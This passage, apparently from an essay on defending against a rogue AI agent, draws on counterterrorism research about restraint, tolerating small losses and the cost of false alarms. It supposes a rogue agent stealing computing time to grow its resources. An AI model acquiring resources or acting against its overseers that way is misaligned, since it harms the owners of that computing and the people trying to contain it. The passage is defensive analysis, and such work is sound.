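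Defenders also have to tolerate some losses. Kydd and Walter recommend that governments avoid exaggerating the danger of terrorism, which they say is about as likely to harm an average American as lightning is. Mueller and Stewart argue that politicians have more freedom to show restraint than they think. After a suicide bomber killed 241 American service members in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan gave a few speeches and withdrew the troops, and voters reelected him the next year. But restraint can also make a defender look weak. Kydd and Walter report that Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon in 2000 convinced Hamas that Israeli resolve was weakening.

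Some small losses are more dangerous when the attacker is a rogue agent. If it defaces $1 million worth of websites, the owners can repair them, but if it steals $1 million worth of computing time, it can use that time to grow. Defenders can therefore be patient about vandalism, but they should respond quickly to thefts that add to the agent's resources.

Hidden enemies are easy to overestimate, and repeated false alarms can erode the public trust that these measures need to work well. After September 11, American intelligence agencies thought as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the country, but by 2005 investigators had found no true sleeper cells. In 2004 the attorney general announced that arrangements for a major attack were 90% complete, but no attack came. People who have heard several such warnings may ignore the next one, and a government cannot isolate thousands of private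 computers if their owners refuse to help. Officials could earn some of that cooperation by reporting after each alarm what they had known, whether the threat was real and how much the response had cost.
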